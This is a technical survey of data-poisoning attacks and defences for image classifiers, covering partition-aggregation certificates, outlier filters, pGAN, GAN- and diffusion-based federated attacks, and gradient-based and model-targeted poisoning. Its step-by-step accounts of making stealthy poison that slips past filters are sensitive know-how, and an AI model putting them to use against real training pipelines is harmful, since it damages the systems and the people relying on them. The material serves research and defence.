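Filters are meant to keep poison out of the training set. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead limits the effect of the poison that does get in. The developer divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, the sum of the pixel values is enough. An attacker who adds an image therefore changes only one part of the data and at most one vote.

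The guarantee follows from counting:

changes tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 30 of 50 models vote for "cat" and 15 for "dog", adding or removing seven images can at worst narrow the result to 23 votes to 22. An eighth could change the outcome. The exact formula subtracts one more vote in some cases to allow for ties. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one image and adding another.

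This certificate applies to a single input and assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, unlike the certified bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, which concerns average performance and depends on the distribution. It also works for neural networks, as long as training is deterministic, and a developer can compute it without having seen the clean data.

Its cost is accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the examples. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images at which at least half of the test images are still certain to get the right label:

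| Data | Number of models | Accuracy of a single model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |

With 3,000 models, each trains on about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right for 93% of images. The 509 changes equal 0.85% of the clean set. Photographs are much harder to learn from so few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate covers nine images out of 50,000, or 0.018% of the clean set. The accuracy is 70%, compared with 92.8% for the standard network that Engstrom and colleagues later used. Using more models lowers both the certificate and the accuracy.

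For an availability attack, the CIFAR-10 result means that no nine images can push the accuracy below 50%. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because the calculation lets the attacker choose different poison for each test image, whereas an availability attack has to damage them all with the same poison. With k models, the guarantee can never cover more than k/2 changes, or 25 for the 50-model version, but Engstrom and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, which counts as 2,000 changes. Such a certificate also cannot help against unlearnable examples, because the attacker alters the entire training set.

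Levine and Feizi obtained much better figures for attackers who can change only labels. Because the images can be trusted, all the models can share features learned without labels from the whole set, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy and tolerated 392 flipped labels. The guarantee is strong, but it covers a comparatively weak threat, since neural networks already cope well with random label flips.

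The partition method's robustness is within a constant factor of the theoretical maximum if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true and the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Any large improvement would then have to come from models that need less data, as the label-flipping results suggest.

### Certificates and cleaning methods in 2025 and 2026

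Recent work on certificates tries to avoid the loss of accuracy. The voting guarantee assumes that a single poison point is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand and includes this in the ensemble's guarantee. If the individual models are robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts can then give a stronger guarantee than splitting it into many small ones. The method applies only to label flipping, and its exact calculation requires very wide networks.

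Another approach leaves the training procedure unchanged and calculates how far poison could shift the result. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for several kinds of attack, including availability attacks. Its limits are always valid but may be higher than necessary, so a safe model may fail to get a certificate. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to present the first general method for ordinary training that avoids this problem. Such methods are hard to apply to large models, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) acknowledges that voting works for larger models than those it considers.

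Filtering is still common, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls it a dominant defence before training. Newer filters usually compare examples by the features a neural network computes from them rather than by raw pixels or word counts. But most recent results concern integrity attacks. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands* (2026) reports a filter that removes over 98% of the poison in most cases and never more than 8% of the clean recordings. The attack it stops leaves the model's overall accuracy stable at about 95%.

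The same is true of the filter that Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) propose in *SAGE*. An expert inspects a few training examples and marks each as clean or poisoned. The method then flags other examples that resemble the known poison more than the known clean data. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poison images in attacks that each targeted a single test image, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues also tested it on backdoors, but not on availability attacks.

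An earlier method, De-Pois, covers more of the attacks that matter for availability. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), De-Pois is meant to work against label flipping and poison from generative networks as well as targeted attacks. But it assumes that the developer has verified 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues note that its detection accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as this share shrinks to 0.5%. They also cite tests of five other defences that rely on verified clean data, all of which failed when less than 1% of that data was actually poisoned.

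Clustered poison of the kind that Koh and colleagues used may be easier to find than these difficulties suggest, because once an expert has identified one point, the rest are close by. Gulciftci and Gursoy's defence based on neighbour distances might find the cluster without an expert, since it flags points that are too close together, the opposite of what the nearest-neighbour filter does. An attacker who spread the points out to avoid this defence would risk being caught by the filters that the clustering was meant to evade.

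## pGAN: a generative adversarial network that produces plausible poison

The attackers in Koh and colleagues' experiments get past filters because they know what the filters check. An attacker without this knowledge can try to make poison that looks like real data, which should pass many filters at once. pGAN, which Muñoz-González and colleagues published in 2019, trains a neural network to produce such poison. Unlike the 2017 autoencoder method, it lets the attacker choose how much damage to give up for a less conspicuous attack. The trained network can produce any number of poison points without optimising each one.

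### An ordinary GAN

In an ordinary GAN, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial example, such as a picture of a digit. The discriminator D outputs its estimate of the probability that an example is real. Both train on the same formula:

average of ln D(x) over real examples x + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over artificial examples

The discriminator's updates raise this value and the generator's updates lower it. A perfect discriminator outputs 1 for every real example and 0 for every artificial one, which brings the value to its maximum of zero. The generator affects only the second average, which falls as the discriminator's scores for the artificial examples rise. The gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to an artificial image shows how each pixel must change to raise the score, and training adjusts the generator to change its images in that direction.

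Training alternates between the two networks. If the generator reproduces the real data exactly, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every input, and the value is 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label, so the user can ask for a 5 rather than any digit.

### The third network

pGAN is a conditional GAN with a classifier added. The attacker picks a class to poison, for example the 5s, and all the poison carries that label. The three networks have these tasks:

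- The generator produces the poison images.
- The discriminator learns to tell them from genuine 5s.
- The classifier C stands in for the victim's model and trains on the poison together with genuine images of every class.

Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the attacker can set the labels of the poison and has perfect knowledge, so pGAN's classifier can have the same structure as the victim's. An attacker who knew less would have to use a surrogate.

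The objective combines two formulas:

minimise over G, maximise over D and C: α V + (1 − α) W

V = average of ln D(x) over genuine 5s + average of ln(1 − D(c)) over poison images c

W = −[λ × average loss of C on the poison + (1 − λ) × average loss of C on genuine images]

V is the standard GAN objective. W is the negative of the classifier's training loss, so maximising it over C trains the classifier as usual. The generator can lower the total by making the poison look more like genuine 5s, or by making images that the classifier is unlikely to label "5".

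The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between stealth and damage. At α = 1 the classifier has no effect on the generator's training, so the generator learns to produce ordinary 5s, which are harmless. At α = 0 the discriminator has no effect, and the only limit on the poison is the range of values a pixel can take.

The parameter λ is the share of poison in the classifier's training. It also multiplies the classifier's loss on the poison, so when λ is small, the discriminator dominates the generator's updates and the attack is weak. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend a large λ even for an attacker who expects to insert little poison. In most of their experiments, they set λ to 0.9 times the poisoned class's share of the data, or about 0.45 when two classes are equally common.

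One round of training on MNIST consists of these steps:

1. Update the discriminator four times, each time on a batch of genuine 5s and a batch of new poison.
2. Update the classifier four times on genuine images of all classes and new poison, weighted by λ.
3. Update the generator once, to lower the average of α ln(1 − D(c)) − (1 − α) × loss of C on c.

The generator's update in step 3 follows the printed algorithm, which leaves out the factor λ. The algorithm has ln D(c) in the discriminator's update where V has ln(1 − D(c)). This must be a misprint, because it would train the discriminator to classify the poison as genuine.

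pGAN inherits the usual difficulties of training GANs. One of them is mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same image every time. It also has a difficulty of its own, which is knowing when to stop. In an ordinary GAN, a discriminator that is right only half the time indicates that the generator has succeeded. pGAN's poison is supposed to differ from genuine data, so its discriminator should always do better than that.

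### A choice between two images

Suppose the generator could produce either of two images, both labelled "5". Image A gets a score of 0.5 from the discriminator, and the classifier's loss on it is 0.7. Image B gets a score of only 0.05, but the classifier's loss on it is 3. With the usual logarithmic loss, the classifier therefore gives the label "5" a probability of about 50% for image A and 5% for image B. Image A could be an ambiguous scrawl, while image B is probably a clear 3.

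The generator's updates favour whichever image has the lower value of α ln(1 − D) − (1 − α) × loss:

| Image | Discriminator score | Classifier loss | Value at α = 0.9 | Value at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.05 | 3 | −0.35 | −2.71 |

The generator moves towards A, the plausible image, at α = 0.9 and towards B, the image that contradicts the classifier, at α = 0.1. It switches from B to A at an α of about 0.78.

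In practice, Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced ln(1 − D) with −ln D. Both choices stay the same, with values of 0.55 for A and 2.40 for B at α = 0.9, and −0.56 for A and −2.40 for B at α = 0.1. The replacement helps early in training, when the poison is crude and the discriminator scores it near zero. At a score of 0.05, the slope is −20 for −ln D but only about −1 for ln(1 − D), so the generator gets a much stronger training signal.

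### Loss on the poison and loss on clean data

pGAN's generator raises the classifier's loss on the poison itself, whereas the attacker in the bilevel problem raises the victim's loss on clean validation data. Each generator update also treats the classifier's parameters as fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate how the poison changes them. This avoids both the Hessian and the backward pass through training, which makes the method practical for neural networks.

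The shortcut is reasonable because the classifier keeps training. If the classifier can learn to label a poison image "5" without getting anything else wrong, its loss on that image soon falls, and the next updates move the generator's output elsewhere. The loss tends to stay high where the poison contradicts genuine data, for instance where images labelled "5" look like 3s. The classifier cannot fit both the poison and the genuine data there, and it may misclassify some genuine 3s.

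In the one-number model, the shortcut moves the poison in the right direction. With w fixed, the loss on the poison, ½(w − c)², rises as c moves away from w. At c = 3, the trained model is w = 2.1, so the attacker increases c. At c = 1, it is w = 1.9, so the attacker decreases c. In both cases, the poisoning gradient has the same sign as the shortcut's gradient.

The loss on the poison and the validation loss can differ widely when the clean data outweigh the poison. One poison point at c = 10 among nine clean ones leaves the model at w = 2.8, where the loss on the poison is 25.92 and the validation loss is 0.32. Nine poison points at 10 move the model to w = 6, where both losses are 8. The validation loss is then 25 times as large, but the loss on the poison has fallen by more than two thirds. A high loss on the poison can therefore mean that the attack is failing. Koh and colleagues, by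 contrast, required a low loss on the poison under their decoy parameters.

The losses can also diverge if the model has spare parameters. Suppose the one-number model had a second number that it used only for inputs unlike any clean example. Poison of that kind could have a high loss at first, but fitting it would change only the second number, so the loss on clean data would stay the same. Large networks, which can tolerate false labels, come fairly close to this. The discriminator keeps the poison near genuine data, where the model has more difficulty fitting it separately, so the discriminator may add to the damage as well as disguise the poison.

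Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrate the effect of α by attacking a logistic regression classifier on two classes of points that overlap in a plane. At α = 1, the poison covered the same area as the genuine points with its label. At α = 0.2, it shifted to where the two classes overlap, and most of it would not have counted as outliers. At α = 0, it lay far from that overlap. They then added eight poison points to 40 genuine ones. The poison generated at α = 0 moved the decision boundary a lot, but the poison from any higher α hardly moved it. The researchers note that a nonlinear classifier would have given a very different result at α = 0.

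### A filter that compares new data with trusted examples

To test whether the poison could be detected, the image experiments used a filter from *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018). The developer checks a small part of the data by hand and builds a separate detector for each class from these trusted examples. For each new example, the detector draws 20 trusted examples of the same class at random and measures the distance to the fifth closest. It discards the new example if this distance exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets so that, for example, 95% of genuine examples pass.

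Clustering the poison defeated a similar filter in Koh and colleagues' tests, but it should not help here because the detector measures distances only to trusted data. If the trusted data contain poison, however, the attacker can manipulate the detector too.

Paudice and colleagues tested the filter on gradient-based poison against a linear classifier. On the digits 1 and 7, with 800 training images, poison equal to 20% of the clean set raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. With the filter, the error was 7.1%. On Spambase, with 200 training emails, the same fraction of poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter reduced it to 12.0%. Without an attack, the filter barely changed the error on either dataset.

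The filter worked less well against label flipping. Random flips on Spambase raised the error to 18.0%, and the filter reduced this only to 14.9%. An email with a flipped label is still a real email, so on average it lies closer to the genuine examples than optimised poison does. With the filter in place, random flipping therefore did more damage than the optimised attack. Paudice and colleagues concluded that researchers should build the risk of detection into the attack, as pGAN did a year later.

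### Results on digits and shoes

The main experiments used two pairs of similar classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. The poison carried the label "5" in the MNIST experiments and "ankle boot" in the Fashion-MNIST ones. The victim network had two hidden layers and the same structure as the classifier inside pGAN. It trained on 500 images per class, and the filter used another 500 trusted images per class. Each reported error is an average over 50 runs, ten for each of five generators.

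The poison replaced genuine images of the poisoned class, so the two classes stayed the same size and the poisoning fractions are shares of the total. At α = 0.1, the most damaging of the five settings, 40% poison raised the error on MNIST from 2.5% to more than 12%, even though the filter had screened the training data. The error rose less at higher values of α.

An attacker who controls 40% of a two-class training set controls most of one class. Before filtering, 400 of the 500 images labelled "5" were artificial, leaving only 100 genuine ones. The missing 5s may account for part of the increase in error, but the experiment does not separate their effect from the poison's. An error of 12% is modest for so much poison, although filtering the data and disguising the poison both limit the damage.

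The Fashion-MNIST classifier was harder to damage, although its clean error was higher, at 4.75%. Muñoz-González and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability depends on both the shape of the problem and how far apart the classes are.

The poison images looked plausible. At α = 0.3, many of the false 5s differed from genuine ones only in the upper stroke, though some looked much like 3s. The false ankle boots resembled high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, and some of the genuine images were just as hard to classify by eye.

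On MNIST, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images at every α of 0.1 or more. Real handwriting includes odd-looking 5s, which an outlier filter removes, whereas the generator mostly produced typical shapes. The filter therefore slightly raised the share of poison in the training data.

The filter did not discard much of the poison at α = 0 either, when the generator was not trained to disguise it. The researchers suggest that 3s and 5s are so similar that even a picture of a 3 is close enough to the genuine 5s to pass the filter. If so, more distinct classes, such as the 1s and 7s on which the filter had worked well a year earlier, would have shown more clearly whether the discriminator helps.

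A loss-based filter or the alarm that Yang and colleagues proposed might also do better, because both check for high loss, and pGAN is designed to produce high-loss poison when α is low. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not test either defence.

With 20% poison and α = 0.1, pGAN raised the classifier's error by less as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images, even though the number of poison images also grew tenfold. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected this decline because a model that learns from more data is more stable. They suggest that attackers of large datasets will do better with targeted attacks and backdoors. Lu and colleagues later saw the same decline with two gradient attacks.

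### Ten classes, and whether availability still suffers

Their last experiment is an attack of that kind, meant to make a ten-digit classifier mistake 3s for 5s. The attacker used a generator trained against a classifier for only those two digits. When the ten-digit classifier was trained on 10,000 images with 4% poison, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly.

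These results are consistent because the 3s make up about a tenth of the test images, so an increase of 12 percentage points in their error adds only about 1.2 points to the overall error. The poison images are 4% of the data but a much larger share of the 5s. About 900 of 10,000 MNIST images are 5s, so if the 400 poison images again replaced genuine ones, they made up more than two fifths of that class.

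This is an integrity attack when judged by whether the system still does its normal work. The attacker chose the error, and the classifier remained about as good as before on the other digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore call it targeted, or error-specific. In 2017, however, they called their almost identical attack on 8s an availability attack.

The two-class attack had much the same effect on individual images. In a comparison with label flipping, pGAN made the classifier mistake 3s for 5s more often, but not 5s for 3s. If nearly all the errors at 40% poison were 3s mistaken for 5s, the classifier misread more than a fifth of the 3s. This counts as general degradation because half the images were 3s. With ten classes, the same kind of error is confined to a tenth of the images and looks like an integrity violation. The objective allows the attacker to poison several classes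 at once, which might damage a ten-class model more generally, but all the reported experiments poison a single class.

Later papers classify pGAN in different ways. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) counts it as an availability attack. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves that term for attacks that make small changes to the entire training set, and uses "indiscriminate" for those that insert new samples or change existing ones without limit. Under these definitions, pGAN's two-class attack would be indiscriminate, although both kinds of attack aim to lower overall accuracy.

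### How pGAN compares with other attacks

Muñoz-González and colleagues considered it unfair to compare pGAN with ordinary label flipping, which is not designed to avoid detection. They instead compared it with a restricted form of label flipping, which flipped the labels of only those images in one class that were closest to the average image of the other. These flips should be hard to detect. On MNIST, with the filter in place and α = 0.1, pGAN did more damage than the restricted label flipping.

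The restriction probably also made label flipping less harmful. Labelling a 3 as a 5 misleads the classifier little if the image already resembles a 5, whereas a typical 3 labelled "5" conflicts with many genuine images. Since the filter let through most of the undisguised poison at α = 0, it might well have let through ordinary flipped 3s too. Random flipping followed by the same filter would have been a more informative baseline. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether pGAN beats the simplest attack under the experiment's conditions.

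Ramirez and colleagues report that plain label flipping lowers accuracy more than pGAN does when there is no defence. The 2019 paper states this as an expectation and does not measure it.

The 2019 paper supports its claim that flipped labels are easier to detect by citing *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), which proposes a defence based on an example's nearest neighbours. This is compatible with the finding by Paudice and colleagues that flips are harder to detect than optimised poison, because an outlier filter detects examples that are unusual for their class, while label sanitisation detects labels that don't fit the surrounding examples. Label sanitisation could also detect pGAN's poison, because many of its images lie between the classes or look like 3s labelled "5", but the experiments do not include this defence.

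Muñoz-González and colleagues also do not compare pGAN with optimised attacks. They say that back-gradient optimisation would take too much computation on networks and datasets of this size, which is plausible for 400 poison images. But a smaller test on the models attacked in the 2017 experiments would have been feasible, and could have shown how much less damage pGAN does than the slower optimised attacks. They describe pGAN at α = 0 as a suboptimal approximation of those attacks.

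### An independent test of detection

Chen and colleagues tested pGAN on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are much harder to imitate than the small greyscale images of the original experiments. They set α to 0.5 as a compromise between stealth and damage, and used poison equal to 20% of the clean data. Their defence, De-Pois, enlarges a set of verified examples with a GAN and trains a "mimic model" on the result. It then flags any example that gets an unusually low output from the mimic model.

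De-Pois correctly classified 76% of examples as poisoned or clean when the developer had verified 5% of the data, and 83% when the developer had verified 30%. A filter from the certified defences of Steinhardt and colleagues classified about 63% correctly. With 20% of the data verified, De-Pois reached 78% against pGAN and 87% against a targeted attack on the same dataset, which suggests that pGAN's poison was harder to detect. Chen and colleagues observed that raising α made the poison harder for both defences to detect.

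This supports the claim that pGAN's poison is difficult to filter out, even on photographs. The test measured only detection, however. Chen and colleagues say the poison was effective at α = 0.5 but don't report how much accuracy the victim model lost, so the evidence of damage still comes from the original experiments on digits and shoes.

### Later attacks with GANs and diffusion models

Much of the later work on generated poison concerns federated learning, in which a server combines models from many devices, called clients. The server never sees the clients' data, so the poison images don't have to look real, but the models trained on them have to look normal.

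PoisonGAN, from 2020, uses a GAN to produce realistic extra images that strengthen an attack such as label flipping, so the harm comes from the labels and the GAN only supplies more images. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes VagueGAN, which aims to degrade the global model overall. VagueGAN produces blurred, noisy images and keeps the correct labels. The attacker trains it on the data of a client they control, then replaces all of that data with its output.

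VagueGAN balances damage and stealth through a suppression factor κ between 0 and 1. A larger κ weakens the competition between generator and discriminator, so the images keep more noise. VagueGAN trains without a classifier, so the noise is not directed at the victim model's weaknesses. However, the attacker needs only the knowledge that the controlled client already has, which is far less than pGAN assumes.

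The same paper presents a defence. Because a GAN's outputs resemble each other, the models trained on them are unusually consistent, so the server can detect the attacker by tracking each client's models over time. Zhao and colleagues mention another attack with the same general aim, by Psychogyios and others, in which data from a GAN degraded a federated model even early in training.

Much the same group then replaced the GAN with a diffusion model to avoid this weakness. A diffusion model learns from real images with noise added in many small steps. It learns to undo these steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new image. The process is random, which makes the outputs more varied. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an adjustable "poisoning vector" that controls how harmful the images are, and a way to skip steps so that the attack can run on weak devices.

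Their attack also aims at general degradation. They tested seven attacks against eleven defences on five datasets, and report that theirs lowered the global model's performance more than earlier methods did and largely evaded the defences. The results cannot be compared with pGAN's, because the attacker controls whole clients instead of a share of one dataset. The same researchers designed both VagueGAN and the detector that exposed it, so it would be useful for another group to test whether the new attack is as hard to detect as they report.

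Other recent generative attacks are designed to cause specific errors that the attacker chooses. *PoiCGAN* (2026) is a targeted attack on federated learning. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) uses a diffusion model to create starting images suited to the attack, passes them to an existing poisoning algorithm, and keeps the results with the lowest poisoning loss. It reports much higher success rates than earlier methods, including with very little poison, but it covers only targeted poisoning and backdoors.

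## Poisoning modern deep networks

pGAN is fast because its generator ignores how the victim's training will respond to the poison. In 2022 Lu and colleagues trained a generator that takes this response into account. Their attack, total gradient descent ascent, damaged a convolutional network about twelve times as much as back-gradient optimisation did, but the network still recognised 98% of MNIST digits. Two later attacks do more harm. One starts from a bad model and looks for data that would produce it, and the other builds new poison at every training step. In all three, the victim trains a network from scratch on mostly clean data.

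### An attacker who moves first

Lu and colleagues treat the bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training on it.

Gradient descent ascent is a standard way to solve a two-player game numerically. The players take turns, and each follows the gradient of their own loss while treating the other's choice as fixed. But here the attacker's gradient is always zero. The attacker wants to raise the validation loss, which depends only on the validation data and the model's parameters, so changing the poison cannot affect it while the parameters are fixed.

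In the one-number model with c = 3, the victim's model is w = 2.1 and the validation loss is ½(2.1 − 2)². The poison point c does not appear in this expression, so to get a useful gradient, the attacker has to account for how w changes with c. The poisoning gradient, also called the total derivative, includes this effect and is 0.01 here.

For a neural network, the 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues computes the attacker's gradient with the implicit differentiation formula, −Mᵀ H⁻¹ g, whose second derivatives account for how the victim model responds to the poison. After each attacker step, the victim takes 20 training steps to adjust to the new poison. When Lu and colleagues left out the victim's steps, the attack reduced a three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points instead of 1.50.

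They also tried an objective that needs no second derivatives, in which the attacker raises the victim's training loss on the clean data and the poison combined. The gradient of this objective is not zero, but the attack failed, and the convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. An attacker can raise the combined loss by making the poison hard to fit, which need not raise the loss on the clean data.

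pGAN's objective has a similar weakness, yet pGAN did better than this result would suggest. In the MNIST tests by Lu and colleagues, it cost the convolutional network 0.74 points and logistic regression 2.52, compared with 1.11 and 2.79 for total gradient descent ascent. The original pGAN experiments had lacked such a comparison with an optimised attack.

### Producing all the poison at once

In the MNIST tests, back-gradient optimisation had to compute 1,260 poison points (3% of the clean set) one at a time. The 2022 attack instead optimises the weights of a generator, which takes a real training image and its label and returns an altered image that keeps the true label. The attack uses the chain rule to extend the total derivative from the pixels to the generator's weights. One pass through the generator produces all the poison. The running time does not depend on the number of points,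 so an attacker can make tens of thousands.

Before the attack, the generator learns to reproduce its input, as an autoencoder does. The poisoned images therefore start as near-copies of real ones, and in the attacks on the two neural networks they still looked much like real digits at the end. Without this pretraining, the poisoned images were visibly different from the training data, and the attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.41 points.

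The attack also worked on CIFAR-10, where back-gradient optimisation would have taken too much computation. With poison equal to 3% of the clean set, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell by 4.29 points from 69.44%. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, fell by 5.54 points from 94.95%, which roughly doubled the number of mistakes it made. Label flipping lowered the two networks' accuracy by 0.45 and 0.16 points respectively. The attack took 42 hours on the small network and 162 hours on ResNet-18, using eight graphics processors that each handled an eighth of the data.

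Filters gave little protection. When Lu and colleagues discarded the 3% of MNIST training examples with the highest loss, the damage to the convolutional network fell only from 1.11 points to 1.10. Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual training gradients, worked better. It reduced the damage to logistic regression from 2.79 points to 2.13, which they call significant, but reduced the damage to the convolutional network only to 0.98.

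### Starting from a bad model

An attacker who follows a gradient may get stuck at a poor solution, as in the one-number model when c starts below 2. The decoy parameters of Koh and colleagues avoid this by fixing a bad model first and then searching for poison that leads the victim to it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, turned this idea into an attack with a guarantee. The attacker repeats three steps:

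1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison found so far.
2. Find the point on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison.

The target model fits the new point better than the current model does, so adding the point pulls the next model towards the target. In the one-number model, suppose the target is w = 3 and poison points must lie between 0 and 10. The clean model is w = 2, and the loss difference at c is ½(2 − c)² − ½(3 − c)² = c − 2.5, which is largest at c = 10. Adding this point moves the model to 2.8. The procedure then picks 10 again, which overshoots the target and moves the model to 3.45. The next two points are both at 0 and bring the model back to 3.17 and then 2.92. Suya and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with suitable regularisation, the largest loss difference shrinks at least about as fast as (ln n)/n,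 where n is the number of poison points.

They also calculate how many points any attack would need to reach a given target. The victim will learn the target only if no other model has a lower total loss. If another model w does better on the clean data, the poison has to make up the difference:

number of points ≥ (clean loss of target − clean loss of w) / D

D is the largest amount by which w's loss on a single permitted point can exceed the target's. In the example, comparing the target with w = 2 gives a minimum of 4.5/7.5, or 0.6 points. The minimum is highest for models close to the target, at 9/7 or about 1.29, so the attacker needs at least two points.

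The table shows results for linear SVMs. The percentages in brackets are shares of the clean set, and the minimum is the calculated limit for the model the attack produced.

| Data | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Poison points | Minimum for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 1,737 (13%) | 874 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 98.9 | 90.2 | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 |
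| Dogfish | 98.5 | 89.8 | 32 (1.8%) | 15 |
| Dogfish | 98.5 | 82.0 | 89 (4.9%) | 45 |
| Dogfish | 98.5 | 71.7 | 169 (9.4%) | 83 |

The digits were again hard to poison. Even lowering accuracy to 94.6% requires a minimum amount of poison equal to almost 7% of the clean set, which fits the earlier result that 3% barely affected this task. However, this minimum applies to one bad model, and a different model with the same accuracy might require less poison.

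### Classifiers built on pre-trained features

The Dogfish results matter for deep learning because each picture is represented by 2,048 numbers that Inception-v3, an existing image network, computes from the pixels. The victim trains only a linear classifier on these numbers. Developers with little data often work this way because a network already trained on many images supplies useful features. Training only the linear classifier is a convex problem, so attacks on linear models and their guarantees apply here.

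With 169 poison points added to 1,800 clean pictures, the SVM misclassified more than a quarter of the test pictures. Logistic regression was just as vulnerable, with accuracy falling from 98.5% to 72.5% after 181 points were added. The method Koh and colleagues had used to find poison points for their decoy parameters left logistic regression's accuracy at 99.5%, because the search becomes a difficult non-convex problem for this model.

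Suya and colleagues let the attacker choose the 2,048 features freely, with any label. A real attacker would also have to find pictures that produce those features, and such pictures might not exist. The dataset is also small. The results therefore show that the classifier is vulnerable if an attacker can control its features, but they are weaker evidence of how easily someone could poison it with pictures.

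Many other attacks in this setting target particular test images. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* that such attacks often assume the attacker knows the pre-trained network, and that they usually fail when the victim trains the whole network from scratch. In that case, the features change in response to the poison.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied the idea of a target model to networks trained from scratch. They first tested how much an attacker could degrade a model by changing its parameters directly. On MNIST, shifting a convolutional network's parameters by half their overall size reduced its accuracy to 73.24%. Total gradient descent ascent had shifted them further, by about three quarters of their size, but had lowered accuracy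 by only 1.11 points. Much worse models therefore existed close to the clean one, but a poisoning attack could produce them only if some set of training data led to those parameters.

Their attack, gradient cancelling, uses the fact that training can settle only where the gradient is zero. At a bad target model, the clean data have a large gradient that would pull the model back towards good parameters. The poison has to balance it:

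clean gradient + ε × poison gradient = 0

Each gradient is averaged over its own examples and evaluated at the target parameters, and ε is the ratio of poison points to clean points. The attacker adjusts the poison to make the length of this sum as close to zero as possible. The target parameters stay fixed, so the attacker neither retrains the model nor inverts H.

In the one-number model, the nine clean points have a total gradient of 9 × 3 − 18 = 9 at the target w = 3, and a poison point c contributes 3 − c. A single point would have to be at c = 12 to cancel the clean gradient, which is outside the permitted range of 0 to 10. Two points at 7.5 contribute −4.5 each and cancel it exactly. The most negative contribution a permitted point can make is −7, at c = 10, so the attack needs at least 9/7 points, the same minimum that comparing losses gives.

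This attack refines the faster method of Koh and colleagues. The 2023 version works with any differentiable loss, so it also applies to networks with many classes. The poison starts as a random sample of clean images, and the attacker changes the pixels but not the labels.

### The minimum poisoning fraction

The example has a minimum share of poison only because c is limited. Without the limit, one point could always cancel the clean gradient, because the gradient of the squared loss grows with the point's distance. Lu and colleagues show that this holds for least-squares regression in general, so any share of poison above zero can produce any target. For classifiers with the usual losses, the attacker needs a minimum share even if inputs can be any size.

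The reason is easiest to see for logistic regression with two classes. Write m for an example's label times its score, so m is positive if the model is right and large if it is also confident. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Now scale up all the model's parameters slightly, in proportion. Every m grows in the same proportion, and the loss on the example changes at this rate:

−m / (1 + e^m)

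If training has settled at the target, these rates must add up to zero over all the training data. Otherwise, scaling the parameters up or down would reduce the loss further. A bad target gets many clean examples confidently wrong, so scaling it up increases the clean loss. The poison has to decrease its own loss by as much. But a single poison point can contribute at most about −0.28, which it does at m = 1.28. At a smaller m, scaling adds little confidence, and at a larger m the model is already so confident that the loss hardly changes. This gives the minimum:

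ε ≥ average clean rate / 0.28

If the target misclassifies every clean example with m = −1, the clean rate is 0.73 and the attacker needs 2.6 times as many poison points as there are clean examples. If m = −0.1 for every example, the rate is 0.052 and poison equal to 19% of the clean set could be enough. Both targets have zero accuracy, so an attacker needs less poison by choosing a model that is wrong but not confident.

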